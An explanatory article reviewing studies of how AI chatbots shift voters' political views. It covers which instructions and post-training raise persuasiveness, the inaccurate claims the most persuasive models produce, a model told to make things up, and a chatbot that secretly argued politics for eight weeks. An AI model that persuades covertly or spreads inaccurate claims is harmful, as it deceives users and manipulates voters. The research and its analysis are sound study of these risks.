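An average shift of four points on a 100-point scale can change many votes or none, but it is easily misread as a swing of four per cent of the vote. If 100 Trump supporters all move from 20 to 24 on a scale from 0 (complete support for Trump) to 100 (complete support for Harris), the average shift is four points, but no votes change because everyone is still well below 50. If instead 90 of them stay where they are and the other ten move from 30 to 70, the average shift is again four points, but ten people have changed sides.

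The average alone therefore doesn't show how many votes changed. The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand told AFP that about one in 25 Americans switched, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles. In *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, Wilkins gives separate American figures of one in 21 for the pro-Harris chatbot and one in 35 for the pro-Trump one. Myers and Rosenbluth explain that switching means going from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. This definition would also include undecided voters who decided on that candidate.

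Even these figures measure intentions rather than votes, as Rand pointed out, and they apply only to people who have the conversation. Suppose a campaign for Harris wants to reach 100,000 Trump supporters, and one in 50 agrees to talk to its chatbot. If one in 21 of those 2,000 people switches, that makes about 95 switches. If switches fade as quickly as the ratings did, about 32 are left after a month, or 0.03% of the people the campaign wanted to reach. The one-in-50 rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If everybody had the conversation, about 1,600 switches would remain after a month, which could decide a close local race.

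### How other researchers judged the study

Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, thought this number would be low. He told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside an experiment it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage" with such chatbots. But he told Scientific American that the *Nature* paper and a companion study in *Science* were "milestones in the literature". Sacha Altay, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, compared the size of the effects to that of one-on-one conversations with experts.

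Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, called both studies "very robust" in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. He also listed the limits of Lin's study: the participants were volunteers, they knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and nobody measured how they actually voted. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Most participants came from online platforms that pay people for small tasks. Vargiu and Nai also note that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

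Participants who know what an experiment is for may report a change of mind just to please the researchers. This could account for part of the shift, but probably not most of it. Such participants would have had little reason to resist the chatbot that didn't use facts, and they would have had to keep pretending for a month.

It is less clear whether knowing about the persuasion made people easier or harder to persuade. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought the experiments probably understated the effects, because people use AI continually in daily life and may trust it more when it is built into a search engine or messaging service. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that answers a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The evidence so far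 suggests that hidden persuasion of this kind is less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that it barely changed attitudes, while a single open conversation changed them far more.

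## What makes chatbots persuasive, and whether it carries over to real life

On the day *Nature* published Lin's election study, *Science* published a much larger study of what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute led it with Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, and David Rand was one of the two senior authors. Lin is the sixth of ten authors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, credit him with helping to host the models (keeping them running so participants could talk to them) and with reviewing and editing the paper. They don't credit him with designing the experiments or analysing the data, so the findings are mainly the work of his co-authors.

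### How the study worked

The team recruited UK adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues and were balanced between left and right. The team randomised which model a participant talked to, which persuasive strategy it used, and whether it had any information about the participant. The persuasion effect is the average difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

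The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, a slightly larger share than in Lin's American election experiment.

In the abstract of the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, the sum of the samples in three successive studies. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at "more than 42,000". Anyone who joined two of the studies would count twice in the sum, so 76,977 is probably the number of responses rather than people.

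### What raised persuasion

The biggest gains came from post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial training on text, and from the model's instructions.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
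| Using ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from OpenAI's post-training, whose details are secret. Based on the study's estimate of the effect of size, a model would need about 160 times as much computing to become that much more persuasive. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are probably much larger than the newer GPT-4o but were less persuasive.

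The team also did its own post-training, using two methods. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference. For the other method, the team trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick from at least 12 replies the chatbot drafted at each turn. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. That increase seems to be the source of the paper's headline claim that post-training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%", which is about three points in absolute terms.

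A Llama model this small can run on a laptop, so the team warns that groups with few resources could build highly persuasive chatbots. In the experiment, however, a version of GPT-4o picked the replies, so the full system could not have run on a laptop alone.

Instructions mattered about as much. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Some techniques from psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

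Personalisation never added more than one point, even when models had details such as a participant's age, ideology and party. This is reassuring for anyone worried about political messages tailored to personal data. But any chatbot can respond to what a person writes during the conversation, so a profile may add little.

### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the researchers randomised the strategies, not the number of claims.

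A version of GPT-4o with web search then checked the claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the 198 messages they checked all came from the older GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the ratings are as good for the other models.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to be the least accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. People who talked to the fact-heavy version therefore received more true claims as well as more false ones, roughly 15 true and ten false instead of at most eight true and two false.

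The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims. A model probably uses the best-established facts first and then turns to weaker claims, although the study did not test this.

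The researchers also picked the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. Rand told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on volume, a chatbot should have an advantage over any human because it writes much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026, which Lin did not co-author. They compared leading models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points. The AI beat them by 4.6 points and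 beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the *Science* study, because the team assigned the limit at random.

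Debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation but were not detectably more persuasive. This is compatible with the volume explanation, because at 0.3 points per claim the extra claims would add about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

The number of claims may matter less for conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs. When researchers told the AI to be brief, it made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and the effect was no weaker. Only a version without facts clearly lost much of its effect. Perhaps an extra claim adds little once someone has heard a dozen good ones.

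The AI was also better at raising money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI increased it by 21p.

This result matters because changing what people say may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, covers both. According to the later expert study, it shows that effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations are less effective at producing political action. The fundraising AI therefore had narrower instructions, to explain what a donation would achieve.

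The comparison was not entirely fair to the humans. Everything took place in text, so canvassers who rely on a friendly face or voice could not use either, and they could not paste in prepared answers. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but a real campaign might have to tell them.

When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

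### Will people have the conversation?

People were paid to talk to a chatbot in all these experiments. Rand and his co-authors on the *Science* paper call it "a critical bottleneck" that people may not choose to have long, demanding political conversations outside a survey. Participants went on for seven exchanges on average when they could have stopped after two for the same pay, but they had already signed up for a paid study.

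One way around the bottleneck is to slip political arguments into conversations about other things. In a study released in November 2026, Kalla tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

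The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 28 points, the open conversation would have moved people by about ten points, similar to the shift in the *Science* study.

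Kalla's experiment is therefore consistent with the earlier ones. Open conversations again had a large effect, but the effect largely disappeared without one. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The average effect on a population is the share of people who have the conversation multiplied by the effect on each of them. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people in one case were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If each of them moved by ten points, the average shift across all 8,000 would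 be about 0.09 points.

Finding willing people also costs money. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest given that chatbots produce arguments almost for free.

The same multiplication makes Kalla's result somewhat less reassuring. An open conversation works about ten times as well as eight weeks of secret persuasion, but secret persuasion can reach everyone who uses the chatbot. If fewer than about 9% of users agree to an open conversation, the secret version would have the larger total effect. One percentage point could matter in a close election if a company with hundreds of millions of users tried secret persuasion. But Kalla tested only one policy, and people may hold firmer views about candidates.

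### The dispute over real-world effects

Several writers think the laboratory results have not carried over to real life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and a short text conversation with a paid stranger tests neither very well. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by political scientists, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, which would leave persuasive chatbots with a small audience.

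The lack of visible effects is hard to interpret, partly because campaigns have only recently begun to try the technology. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. An average shift of a tenth of a point would also be invisible in election results. Lin's Facebook experiment needed about a million prior sharers in each group to detect a small change in behaviour, and no campaign has published a chatbot test near that scale.

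Persuasive chatbots have probably not yet had a large effect on elections, as sceptics argue. A small effect is much harder to rule out, and the effect could grow if people come to rely on chatbots for political information. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most studies give people no choice about hearing the AI, and so don't consider whether people see AI outreach as legitimate. Voters who resent such outreach may not reply to it.

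### Warning people

Rand has tested a simple way to protect people who do have the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Reed Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present evidence selectively. The idea resembles an accuracy prompt, though Lin was not an author of this paper.

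The warning reduced persuasion by 48%, or about two points on the 0 to 100 scale. As with the *Science* study's 51%, the relative figure sounds larger than the absolute one. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in AI generally, so it probably didn't work only by making them suspicious of the technology. Some participants may still have reported less change because they did not want to seem easily manipulated.

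Simply telling people that an AI intends to persuade them may not make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, doing so did not detectably weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs. The participants in Lin's election experiments also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded them. The useful part of the warning may be the reminder that evidence can be selective. Alternatively, warnings may work better for political opinions than for factual beliefs, a possibility that Orchinik and Rand raise.

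Developers can also build safeguards into the model. When Costello and colleagues asked several models to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. But a campaign can run an open model that does not refuse, and has little reason to show voters a warning.
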